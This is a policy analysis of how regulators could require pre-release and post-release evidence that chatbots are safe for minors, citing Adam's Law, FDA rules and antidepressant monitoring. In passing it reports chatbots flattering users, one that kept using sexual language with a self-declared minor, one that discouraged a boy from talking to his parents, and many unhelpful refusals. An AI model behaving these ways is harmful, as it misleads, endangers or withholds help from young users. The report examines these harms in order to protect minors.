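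Minors lose nothing if a chatbot may not claim to be human, but a ban on flattery is harder to apply. ITIF argues that legislators should leave such language alone, partly because one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them sycophantic. It also cites a study in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. That finding is a better argument for restricting flattery than for allowing it, because users can like something that does them no good, much as the students in Turkey overestimated how much GPT Base had taught them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict.

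The case for a ban is strongest for companion chatbots, because no trial has shown that they help minors. But a ban without exceptions gives companies no reason to test whether a safer companion could help. A ban that exempted products with good trial evidence would protect minors just as well until a product qualified.

### Who supports the other approaches

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a California ballot measure to regulate chatbots, but they dropped it after child safety and civil society groups objected that such rules should go through the legislature. Legislators then built on the proposal in SB 1119, which became Adam's Law. The law relies mainly on operators' own assessments, with audits later.

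In a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, OpenAI (2026) praised it for combining protection with continued access. OpenAI said that in any given week, almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users use it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. Many of them may also confide in it, so the figure is weak evidence about emotional use. OpenAI also defended memory, saying it allows ChatGPT to recognise worrying patterns. That is plausible, but memory might also deepen an adolescent's attachment, and only a trial that switches it on and off could show which effect is larger.

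The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed a June draft as too prescriptive, and American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies are also trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

ITIF would rather rely on parental controls, common industry standards and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. It warns that a vague duty to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful material on topics like mental health. KIDBench found many unhelpful refusals, which makes that concern credible. Although ITIF is critical of most chatbot regulation, it accepts that the riskiest products need evidence, and it praises a Utah law that requires testing to ensure that a mental health chatbot poses no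 greater risk than a human therapist.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, wants an outside evaluator to approve every chatbot that minors are likely to use. It also wants strict liability, and many of the other proposals include some right to sue. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict harms. But on its own it does nothing until someone has been injured, and a family can rarely prove what a chatbot contributed to a child's distress.

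### Where the federal bills stand

None of the main federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The GUARD Act went to the full Senate on April 30 (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The House passed a package of child safety bills in June, but it differs from the Senate's versions, so the outcome is unclear (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026).

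The main dispute is over liability. Senators want a legal duty to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, but the House version does not go that far, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

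U.S. senators have introduced other bills that have not advanced as far, including the *CHAT Act 2.0*, the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) and the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes.

| Bill | Main provisions on chatbots and minors | Latest known step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban on AI companions for minors | Senate committee approved it 22–0, April 30 |
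| House package (KIDS Act) | Chatbot safeguards and public education | House passed it, June 29 |
| Senate Commerce Committee package | Privacy safeguards and "family accounts" through which parents manage use | Committee approved it unanimously, August 5 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Different rules for educational, companion and therapeutic chatbots | Introduced in July |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Safety, privacy and parental controls | Introduced in June |
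| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on design, advertising and use of data | Introduced in March |

The GUARD Act, CHAT Act 2.0 and the Youth AI Privacy Act would not require an operator to test its product on real or simulated people before release. The Youth AI Privacy Act would authorise $50 million a year from 2027 to 2030 for research on how chatbots and other technologies affect young people.

### What Adam's Law requires before release

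California's Adam's Law has stricter evidence requirements. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to include some general assistants that keep up a relationship with a user. Customer service bots and some other products are exempt. The invented homework assistant would probably count as a companion chatbot because it has a voice and remembers its users.

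From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits minors must do the following before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot:

- Assess the risks to minors and summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm.
- Describe its methods, citing the public benchmarks and research it consulted.
- Describe any evaluations that do not rely on public benchmarks. If it used only public ones, it must justify doing no others.
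- Describe any child safety organisation, expert or researcher that helped it develop new methods.
- Take reasonable measures against the risks it found, and document them.

Requiring a justification is useful because developers can train a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it safer. But the law does not define a good justification. An operator might write that it could not afford other tests, and the law does not clearly exclude that reason.

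An operator that bars minors does not have to assess the risks to them, but it must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. If its system misclassifies 12% of minors as adults, as OpenAI's reportedly once did, those minors will use a product that nobody has assessed for risks to minors. An operator that admits minors may skip age checks if it gives every user the minors' protections, which would suit the operator of the homework assistant.

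Adam's Law also restricts the product directly. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in a minor or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, among other things. By default, a minor can use an operator's chatbots for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. Memory is also off by default, although an operator with effective safeguards can turn it on for users aged 16 and 17. The homework assistant could not use last week's conversation to help a 14-year-old with fractions unless a parent had turned memory on. A trial in which every 14-year-old had memory turned on would therefore overestimate how many would use it in practice.

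### Audits under Adam's Law

An operator needs an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later. It needs another every two years after that. A large company that launched a chatbot in September 2027 could wait about 15 months for its first audit, but a company that entered the market in 2030 would need one before launch.

Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audits, though not from the risk assessment. If each of the invented assistant's 200,000 users paid $50 a year, its operator would earn $10 million and need no audit until then. The exemption protects start-ups from a real cost, but revenue is a poor measure of risk. A free companion chatbot that earned $10 a year from each user could have nearly 50 million users and its operator would still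 be exempt.

The audit mainly checks whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. The auditor must describe the operator's tests of its safeguards but does not have to test the chatbot. An auditor who reads only the operator's documents could find a good alert policy and miss a failure like the one testers found in ChatGPT for Teens, where no alert reached the parent.

The operator chooses and pays the auditor. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. One version bars financial ties and payment that depends on the result. The other omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 would set its own. Both versions have the same dates and exemption.

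### What Adam's Law leaves out

The most important omission is a pass mark. Suppose an operator finds that its chatbot mishandles 20% of messages about self-harm, then reduces the rate to 5%. The operator has to decide for itself whether that reduction is reasonable, and a court may have to settle the question years later. The legislature could have told a state agency to set limits and revise them. There are good reasons not to write a number into the statute itself, since benchmarks go out of date quickly and companies would aim for exactly the required score.

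Adam's Law also does not require trials of how a chatbot affects minors, such as whether it makes them lonelier or teaches them anything. It does require an operator to test its interface with representative samples of minors and parents by January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, but only to check whether they can find and use the safety features.

The law covers foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination, but not poorer learning. A homework assistant could therefore pass its risk assessment without anyone mentioning that it lowered exam scores by 17%, as GPT Base did in Turkey. The "reasonable child" standard is also a weakness, because the adolescents most attracted to a warm chatbot may be unusually anxious or have little support at home.

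Outsiders will see little of the evidence. An operator must publish a child safety policy and a high-level summary of each audit, and send the Attorney General a somewhat fuller summary. The Attorney General can obtain the whole report for cause but must keep it confidential. The operator does not have to publish its risk assessment. This secrecy protects trade secrets, as the legislature intended, but it also prevents researchers from repeating the tests and parents from comparing products.

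Earlier drafts were stricter. The June version would have required operators to consider data from actual use and differences between age groups, and let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. Successive summaries reproduced in CalMatters (2026) show that legislators also removed an annual public report by the Attorney General and a duty to ensure that a chatbot does not pose an unreasonable risk to minors.

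Public prosecutors enforce the risk assessment requirement and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over harm from certain breaches of the product rules, such as a missing crisis protocol, but not over a missing risk assessment.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model state bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would take the release decision away from the operator. A state agency would write standards covering mental health, physical harm, data practices, age-appropriate design and financial exploitation, and an independent evaluator would have to certify that a chatbot met them before its release. The bill covers any chatbot open to the general public, so it would apply to general assistants too.

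The agency would assign an evaluator from a list of at least five. Operators would pay fees, scaled to their size, into a state fund, which would pay the evaluators. This would remove a conflict of interest in Adam's Law, under which an auditor who finds too many faults may lose a client. No evaluator could serve the same operator for more than two consecutive cycles.

The model bill would require evaluators to do their own testing, which would include trying to defeat the safeguards, simulating minors of different ages and holding long conversations. Their reports would be public. The bill is better than Adam's Law on all of these points, but it does not require trials with minors, and its categories of harm do not mention learning.

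Its timetable would not work as written, because some operators would face an evaluation before the standards existed. The agency would have 180 days from the effective date to develop the standards, but operators of existing chatbots would have to submit to evaluation within three months.

The rule on data could also obstruct safety testing. The bill would bar operators from using minors' conversations for "model training", a term it defines broadly enough to include evaluating a chatbot to improve it. That might prevent an operator from checking whether its simulated students write like real ones. The Youth AI Privacy Act avoids this problem by allowing operators to use minors' data to identify and address risks of harm.

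A certified operator could still be sued, and would be liable for any actual injury its chatbot caused, even if it had taken all reasonable care. Companies might respond by barring minors altogether, even from products that would have helped them.

### How the FDA handles chatbots sold as treatment

The FDA can already demand evidence before release if a company sells software as a treatment, because such software can count as a medical device. Whether it does depends largely on what the company claims. The FDA's rules cover a chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression, but probably not a general assistant, even if it comforts far more depressed adolescents. Adam's Law reinforces this distinction by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a minor unless the FDA regulates it as a device for that purpose.

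*FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes a November 2025 discussion in which the FDA asked outside experts on its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression. Members of the committee, which only advises the agency, were more cautious than most legislators. Several wanted a clinician to oversee the chatbot. John Torous, a psychiatrist, said companies should have to prove that their chatbots do not lead to the worst outcomes. He also asked what researchers should compare such a chatbot with, and suggested medication, a walk or a conversation with a chatbot about something else.

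The FDA then asked about selling the same product without a prescription. Committee members wanted randomized trials run by someone other than the developer, and evidence from several years of use. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, asked for years of safety data on thousands of people, since hundreds of thousands might use the product. Even a study of 3,000 patients with no serious injuries could not rule out 300 serious injuries among 300,000 users.

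The committee was most worried about patients aged 21 and younger. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said its chair, Ami Bhatt. Members wanted child psychiatrists to help develop any such product, and one proposed that the product switch itself off after a set time. But Bhatt also called young people's lack of access to care "incredibly unfair", and refusing approval would not help an adolescent who is waiting months for a therapist.

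DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper the FDA published in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI. Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the agency suggests examining a device somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. The exam would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication, and performance across different populations. A device that passed would then go through real-world testing. Riskier products might run alongside clinicians without affecting care. The standard might be the performance of a typical clinician or the consensus of a panel.

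Comparing a model with doctors is better than relying on a benchmark alone, but the comparison has limits. An exam can cover a small part of medicine because examiners know roughly what else a person who passes can do. A model may answer difficult questions correctly and then fail an easy one for no obvious reason. A doctor's mistakes also usually affect only that doctor's patients, whereas one fault in a model can affect every user on the same day. A regulator should therefore set separate limits on dangerous errors, even for a device that does better than doctors on average.

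The paper is a request for comments and creates no new rules. The comment period closed on October 19. One of its questions is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That would be a bad exchange for a treatment aimed at suicidal adolescents.

### When an update needs new evidence

Operators update their products constantly, so the rule for retesting may matter as much as the rule for the first release.

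| Scheme | What triggers new evidence | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, risk assessment | A new version, release or other update that materially changes functionality or performance | The operator |
| Adam's Law, audit | Every two years, and before a substantial modification that the risk assessment shows to increase the risk | An auditor whom the operator chooses |
| Model bill | Any substantive change, including to model weights, filters or data practices; at least once a year | An evaluator whom the state assigns |
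| FDA device rules | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | The manufacturer, with FDA review |

Adam's Law gives the operator too much control. An update needs an early audit only if the operator's own assessment shows that the risk has increased, so a careless assessment can mean that a riskier update gets no early audit. The operator also judges whether a change is material, and could easily overlook a small change that matters. For example, adding a line to the hidden instructions that tells the assistant to be warmer might affect adolescents more than a new model would.

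The model bill has the opposite problem. An operator that replaced its model four times a year and adjusted its filters every month could need 16 evaluations a year. With 50 such operators and five evaluators, each evaluator would have to complete about three a week. The evaluations would become superficial, or operators would delay useful safety fixes to avoid more evaluations.

Medical device regulation includes a compromise that would suit chatbots well. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the device must achieve and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any significant change outside the plan still needs a new review.

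For the homework assistant, such a plan might let the operator replace the model whenever the new version passes a fixed set of accuracy and safety tests, including scenarios the developers have never seen. It might also allow stricter filters after a quick check for unnecessary refusals. It would not cover adding a romantic persona or admitting 10-year-olds.

These plans work best when the manufacturer can predict how a change will affect the device. A new general-purpose model may behave differently in ways that nobody listed, and a company that rents its model from a supplier may not even know when the supplier has changed it. The FDA's discussion paper raises this problem without solving it. An operator could reduce the risk by requiring its supplier to announce every change and by keeping the old version available until the new one has passed testing.

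The operator should compare each update with a fixed standard as well as the previous version. Suppose an assistant mishandles 1% of messages about self-harm, and the rules allow each update to be up to half a percentage point worse than the one before. Six updates in a row could pass and still raise the rate to 4%.

### How much evidence each product needs

CHAT Act 2.0 already divides chatbots by risk, with tiers for educational chatbots, companions and mental health chatbots. Minors could use the mental health chatbots only under a licensed professional's supervision. The idea is good, but the definitions leave a gap. The educational tier excludes any chatbot that can offer companionship, and the companion tier covers only those whose main purpose is companionship. The hypothetical homework assistant can keep a student company but is mainly for homework, so it seems to fit no tier.

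It would be better to classify a product by what it can do and how minors actually use it. The standard below is this report's own and combines the trials, tests and rules described so far. No regulator has adopted it. Each level includes the safety tests of the one above.

| Product | Evidence before release | Who checks it | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework tool without memory | Accuracy tests; simulated minors using the whole product; a randomized trial if the operator claims that students learn more | Operator, plus an outside tester with unseen scenarios | Repeat the simulated tests; repeat a short learning trial if the tool starts giving answers differently |
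| General assistant with memory | Simulated conversations spread over several weeks; a trial with memory on and off that measures mood, dependence and time with friends | Independent evaluator who publishes the results | A new comparison if memory, voice or personality changes |
| Companion chatbot | A trial showing more benefit than a cheap alternative, with months of follow-up and separate results for vulnerable adolescents | Outside body that can refuse release | New approval for any change to personality or memory |
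| Chatbot sold as treatment | Independent randomized trials in adolescents with the condition; clinicians who can take over | FDA | An approved change plan or a new application |

The invented assistant belongs with general assistants because it has memory and perhaps 19% of its users would seek emotional support from it. It would also need a learning trial, since its operator advertises that it improves understanding. If monitoring later showed that many students used it mainly for companionship, it should then have to meet the standard for companions.

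The regulator has to choose a pass mark for the simulated tests. Suppose the 200,000 students each have 100 conversations a year, and one in 1,000 conversations mentions suicide, making 20,000 in total. A 1% limit on dangerous answers in these conversations would permit 200 a year, which seems far too many. A 0.1% limit would permit 20, and the operator could show that the assistant meets it with about 3,000 independent tests on suicide and no failures. Twenty is still an uncomfortable number, but testing against a stricter limit would take tens of thousands of distinct scenarios.

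All 784 students needed to compare memory and voice would have the assistant, so the trial would also need about 260 students without the assistant to detect an average effect on learning of 0.2 standard deviations. Even then, the trial would be too small to give reliable separate results for 13- and 14-year-olds, so the operator would have to recruit more students of those ages or begin with ages 15 to 17.

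The regulator could approve some features of the product and refuse others. If students learned more but those whose assistant had memory saw noticeably less of their friends, it could approve the assistant without memory. If the operator replaced the model in the middle of the school year, the operator would repeat the 3,000 tests with new scenarios, as well as the accuracy tests. It would need another full trial only if the new version taught students differently.

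## Detecting harm after release

A trial of about 1,000 students would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one student in 10,000, so an operator has to keep looking for harm after it releases an assistant. Drug regulators have done this for decades. Their experience with antidepressants shows that it is hard to learn from individual cases and that a warning can have effects of its own.

### How the FDA monitors medicines after approval

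The oldest method is voluntary reporting. Doctors, patients and relatives can report an adverse event to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must forward the report to the FDA. Nobody knows how many events go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took each drug, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm.

Analysts check whether an event appears unusually often among the reports about one drug. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention suicidal behaviour, compared with 1,000 of 50,000 about other drugs. The odds are 200 to 800 for that drug and 1,000 to 49,000 for the others, a ratio of about 12. *Pharmacovigilance of SSRIs in Children and Adolescents with Depression*, a 2026 analysis of FDA reports, found that suicide-related events were reported unusually often for all four antidepressants it examined in minors. But depressed adolescents are more likely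 than most patients to become suicidal whatever they take, so a harmless antidepressant could also produce a high ratio.

The FDA also actively monitors health records through Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems. Each member runs the agency's queries on its own records. For example, it might count how many 12- to 17-year-olds went to hospital within 90 days of starting a drug, and how many similar patients did after starting a different drug. Unlike voluntary reports, these records show how many people used each drug. But they omit anything a patient never told a doctor, and the comparison can be skewed if doctors gave one of the drugs to sicker patients.

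The FDA also reviews harm to minors separately. For 18 months after a drug's label gains new pediatric information, the agency's pediatric specialists examine the adverse event reports, and an outside committee can discuss them in public. This additional review still relies largely on the same voluntary reports.

No equivalent of Sentinel exists for AI assistants. An insurer's records contain both the prescription and the hospital visit, but an assistant's operator has only the record of use, and a hospital has only the record of injury.

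### How pooled trials revealed a risk from antidepressants

In 1990 the psychiatrist Martin Teicher and several colleagues described six adults who they believed had become suicidal because of the antidepressant Prozac. Laughren (2006), in the FDA memo *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)*, recounts that the agency had a large number of similar reports, but their timing closely tracked Teicher's paper and other publicity. At a meeting in 1991, families described suicides that they blamed on Prozac, while its manufacturer presented pooled trials that showed no increase in risk. Most of the FDA's advisers concluded that there was no clear evidence of a higher risk in adults.

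The evidence on minors came later, from trials that companies had run mainly to test whether antidepressants worked in this age group. A 2002 BBC documentary about the antidepressant paroxetine prompted the FDA to request the manufacturer's trial data. The FDA later requested data from the makers of other antidepressants and pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. During the first few months, about 4% of those taking an antidepressant showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. No participants died by suicide. Laughren calls this the first systematic demonstration of a causal link between antidepressants and suicidality.

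A doctor who treated 50 depressed adolescents would have expected one suicidal patient without antidepressants and two with them, a difference the doctor couldn't have distinguished from chance. A typical trial, with about 90 patients in each group, would have had about two cases on placebo and four on the drug, still too few to rule out chance. If several operators of AI assistants measured self-harm in the same way, researchers could pool their trials and detect a harm that no single trial would reveal.

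The finding has limits. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports that the trials typically excluded patients who were already suicidal, and that another analysis with different methods put the risks at 3% and 2%. Later reviews disagree about the size of the risk. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* cites one that found a 58% higher risk at ages 6 to 18, and several that found no significant increase except with the drug venlafaxine.

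The FDA then pooled 372 trials with almost 100,000 adults. Among those under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on an antidepressant as on placebo. The drugs had little net effect in adults aged 25 to 64 and appeared protective in those 65 and older.

### Whether the warning itself did harm

In October 2004 the FDA ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to antidepressant labels, and they did so early in 2005. The warning tells doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need for treatment and to watch new patients closely. The agency extended it to young adults in 2007.

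In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. According to The Hospitalist, the review found that doctor visits for depression fell by 20–50% or less depending on the measure, with visits down 20–40% and antidepressant use down 20–50%. Only one study measured whether doctors monitored patients' suicidal thoughts more closely, as the FDA had intended, and it found no evidence that they did. After the drop in care, suicide deaths rose, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a proxy for suicide attempts.

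*A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, *Regulation*, 2026) goes further, linking the boxed warning to 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults. It argues that doctors avoided diagnosing depression because they feared lawsuits. It recommends that the FDA remove the box and move the information to a less prominent part of the label if doctors still need it.

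Stone, Mosholder and Hammad respond in Regulation's *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (2026) that the timing does not fit. Prescribing to young people fell by 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, but suicide rates at ages 15 to 19 also fell in that period, by 30% for girls and 13% for boys. Prescribing had returned to its 2004 level by 2011, before the steep rise in girls' suicides began in 2013 or 2014. They also point out that prescribing fell in 2005 for every age group up to 54. Companies were cutting their spending on promotion at the time, which may explain part of the decline.

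Stone and his co-authors are partly defending their own research, since two of them worked on the FDA's pooled analysis of adults. National trends also cannot prove that the warning was harmless. But the delay seriously weakens the claim that the warning caused thousands of deaths. Many of the studies that find harm project the earlier trend forward and attribute any departure from it to the warning, so they can also pick up the effects of other changes at the time, such as the publicity that preceded the warning. *Barriers to Care Remain* (2026), the critics' reply in Regulation, argues that the original trials were not designed to measure suicidality and that the warning creates barriers to care in practice.

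The most reasonable conclusion is that antidepressants make some young patients suicidal, that treatment fell for several years after the warnings, and that nobody knows how that decline affected deaths. A regulator that warns parents about an assistant should measure what happens next, including whether adolescents who stop using it find help elsewhere.

### Deaths that coincide with use

If millions of adolescents use an AI assistant, some of them will die by suicide whatever effect the assistant has. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 1,952 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021, a rate of 9.0 per 100,000. Boys' rates have since fallen, so the current figure may be somewhat lower.

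Suppose 10 million American adolescents use an assistant every week. At the 2021 rate, about 900 of them would die by suicide in a year, or 17 a week, and nearly all would have used the assistant in the week before. If the assistant raised the risk by 10%, about 990 would die, and if it lowered the risk by 10%, about 810 would. In all three cases, hundreds of families would find recent conversations with the assistant on their child's phone.

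A difference of 90 deaths is too large to be due to chance, but researchers would recognise it only if they knew how many deaths to expect among these adolescents. Those who confide in chatbots may already have been at higher risk. Among the hypothetical homework assistant's 200,000 users, the expected number is 18 deaths a year, so a 10% change would be about two deaths.

Individual cases are still worth investigating. If a boy dies and a transcript shows that an assistant discouraged him from talking to his parents, the operator must fix that fault, whether or not it contributed to his death.

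### What teenagers and parents write online

Posts on discussion sites resemble voluntary reports because people choose to write them and nobody knows how many others had the same experience. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI for companionship or emotional support, 1,489 from Reddit communities for teenagers and 139 from communities for parents. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts after comparing its decisions with their own.

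| Subject | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or unsuitable content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see. Parents notice late nights and explicit messages, but a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks harmless even if they read it. This is plausible, but parents may also post mainly when something has alarmed them. It also matters that many of their posts concern younger children, so the two groups are not describing the same population.

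*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. Some users described having a panic attack when a site was down, or feeling guilty about liking someone at school because it might hurt the chatbot. One reported that a chatbot kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. Studies like this are best at finding harms that few operators would think to list, such as guilt towards a chatbot.

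Neither study can show how common any of this is. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, so dependence was bound to feature heavily. Their model missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts in a test, and nobody verified the writers' ages. Both studies also miss adolescents who do not use Reddit, and probably many who are too unwell to write or have nothing remarkable to report.

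### Counting adverse events

The operator of the invented homework assistant should define an adverse event before release, so that it cannot change the definition once it sees the numbers. It could count any of the following if it happens during use or within 30 days afterwards:

- a suicide attempt or other self-harm that needs medical care
- sexual exploitation, or a threat of it
- exposure of private information to someone who should not have it
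- severe distress about the assistant, including when it is unavailable
- a death from any cause

As in drug safety monitoring, a harmful event counts whether or not the assistant caused it. The operator should separately count product failures, such as a dangerous reply that did no known harm. Reports could come from students, parents, schools and the conversations themselves.

A count of serious events means little without the number of users. Suppose the operator learns of 12 serious events among 40,000 users in October and 20 among 100,000 users in November. The count has risen by two-thirds, but the rate has fallen from 3 to 2 per 10,000 users.

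The operator should also publish hours of use. Suppose 50,000 students type to the assistant, 50,000 use voice, and each group has 30 events. The rate per user is the same, but if the voice group spent twice as many hours with the assistant, its rate per hour is half as high. Parents probably care more about the risk per user, while the hourly rate can help the operator investigate whether longer use contributes to the harm.

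An outside team should have the data and be free to publish its own counts of adverse events, as in a trial. Otherwise the operator could reduce the apparent number by looking less carefully.

### Releasing the assistant in stages

An operator could easily release an assistant to a random group of students first. It might admit 2,000 students, then 20,000, then all 200,000, and check the results before each expansion. If it found no case of a particular harm among the first 2,000, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. If it still had found none at 20,000, the limit would be 1 in 6,700, and at 200,000 it would be 1 in 67,000. These figures assume that the operator learns of every case, which is optimistic.

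To detect harms that also happen without the assistant, the operator needs a comparison group. In the last stage, it could admit a random half of the remaining students in September and the rest in January. Suppose 10 in 10,000 adolescents normally need hospital treatment for self-harm over those four months. With about 100,000 students in each half, the operator would expect about 100 cases in each. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 145 in the half with access, but could easily miss a smaller increase.

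Both halves of the comparison would need the same source of information about hospital visits, such as medical records that families agree to share. This would connect what operators know with what hospitals know, but only for families who agree. Because the comparison is research on minors, it would also need the permission, assent and ethics review that a trial requires.

### Following a sample of users

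Slow changes, such as losing touch with friends, will rarely lead to an adverse event report. To detect them, an operator has to follow the same students over time, which is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, mostly because many of the others had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return, so the study lost many of the users who mattered most for detecting harm.

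After correcting for these losses as far as they could, Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up heavy or personal use had somewhat lower well-being and spent less time with other people. But they measured time with others only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. They also had no information about changes Character.AI made to its product between the surveys.

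Unlike outside researchers, an operator can contact its users directly and knows when it changed the product. For the invented assistant, an independent team could choose 2,000 students at random as they sign up, obtain their assent and their parents' permission, and ask them about mood, sleep and friends every school term. The team should keep contacting students who stop using the assistant, since some may have stopped because it harmed them. If the team lost the same share of participants as Zhang and colleagues did, only about 740 would remain after a year.

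### When to roll back an update

An operator can return every user to the previous version of its software within hours, whereas a drug company has to retrieve tablets from pharmacies and homes. But the operator needs to set its thresholds for doing so in advance, because once it has invested in a new version, it will be tempted to explain away bad results.

In a trial, a single dangerous reply is a good reason to suspend the assistant. That rule would not work for 200,000 students. An assistant that barely met a limit of 0.1% dangerous answers in conversations about suicide would give about 20 dangerous answers a year, so the operator would have to suspend it nearly twice a month. The following rules might be more practical.

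| What the operator finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A dangerous reply that testers can easily reproduce | Returns to the previous version the same day, or disables the feature if the fault is older |
| A dangerous reply that testers cannot reproduce | Adds the scenario to its tests and reviews similar conversations |
| Serious events 50% above the expected monthly number | Stops admitting students and asks the outside team to investigate |
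| Worse mood or less time with friends in the followed sample | Switches off the suspected feature for a random half of users and compares them |

The third threshold is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching real increases. If the operator expects 20 serious events a month, it will investigate at 30. Chance alone will produce 30 or more in about 2% of months, so there is roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-month school year. If the true rate doubled, the operator would notice within a month about 95% of the time. If it rose by only a quarter, a single month's count would reach 30 less than 20% of the time, so the operator should also check the total over several months.

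Withdrawing an assistant can also do harm. Some of the posts Namvarpour and colleagues collected came from minors who had lost access to a chatbot that helped them cope. An operator should therefore restore an older version instead of switching the assistant off, unless the older version has the same fault. If the operator has to switch the assistant off, it should tell students why and leave links to human help in place.

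### How well a detector can find students in crisis

Many of these counts depend on software that detects signs of crisis in conversations. Suppose a detector checks a million minors, of whom 0.1%, or 1,000, are in crisis. It flags 90% of those in crisis (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of the others (its specificity).

| | In crisis | Not in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
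| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

Only 1 in 1,000 minors is in crisis, so false alarms outnumber true ones even though the detector seems very accurate. About 1 in 12 of the minors it flags is in crisis.

A stricter detector might have 99.9% specificity but only 70% sensitivity. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 9,990, but miss 300 minors in crisis instead of 100. The better choice depends on what happens after an alert. Showing a helpline number to 9,990 adolescents who do not need it does little harm, so the operator can use the more sensitive setting for that. A message to parents should require the stricter setting, and usually a trained person should read the relevant part of the conversation first. If each review took 10 minutes, reviewing the 10,890 alerts from the more sensitive detector would take about 1,800 hours.

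The calculation assumes the detector judges each minor once. If it instead judges every conversation with 99% specificity, a student who has 100 conversations a year has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. But false alarms would probably cluster among students who write dark stories or joke about dying. An operator that reports a detector's accuracy should state whether the figure is per message, per conversation or per person.

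### What companies have published about users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. A similar share showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not publish separate figures for minors. The Decoder has reported that 100 million weekly users are under 18. If 0.15% of them also had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 150,000 minors a week.

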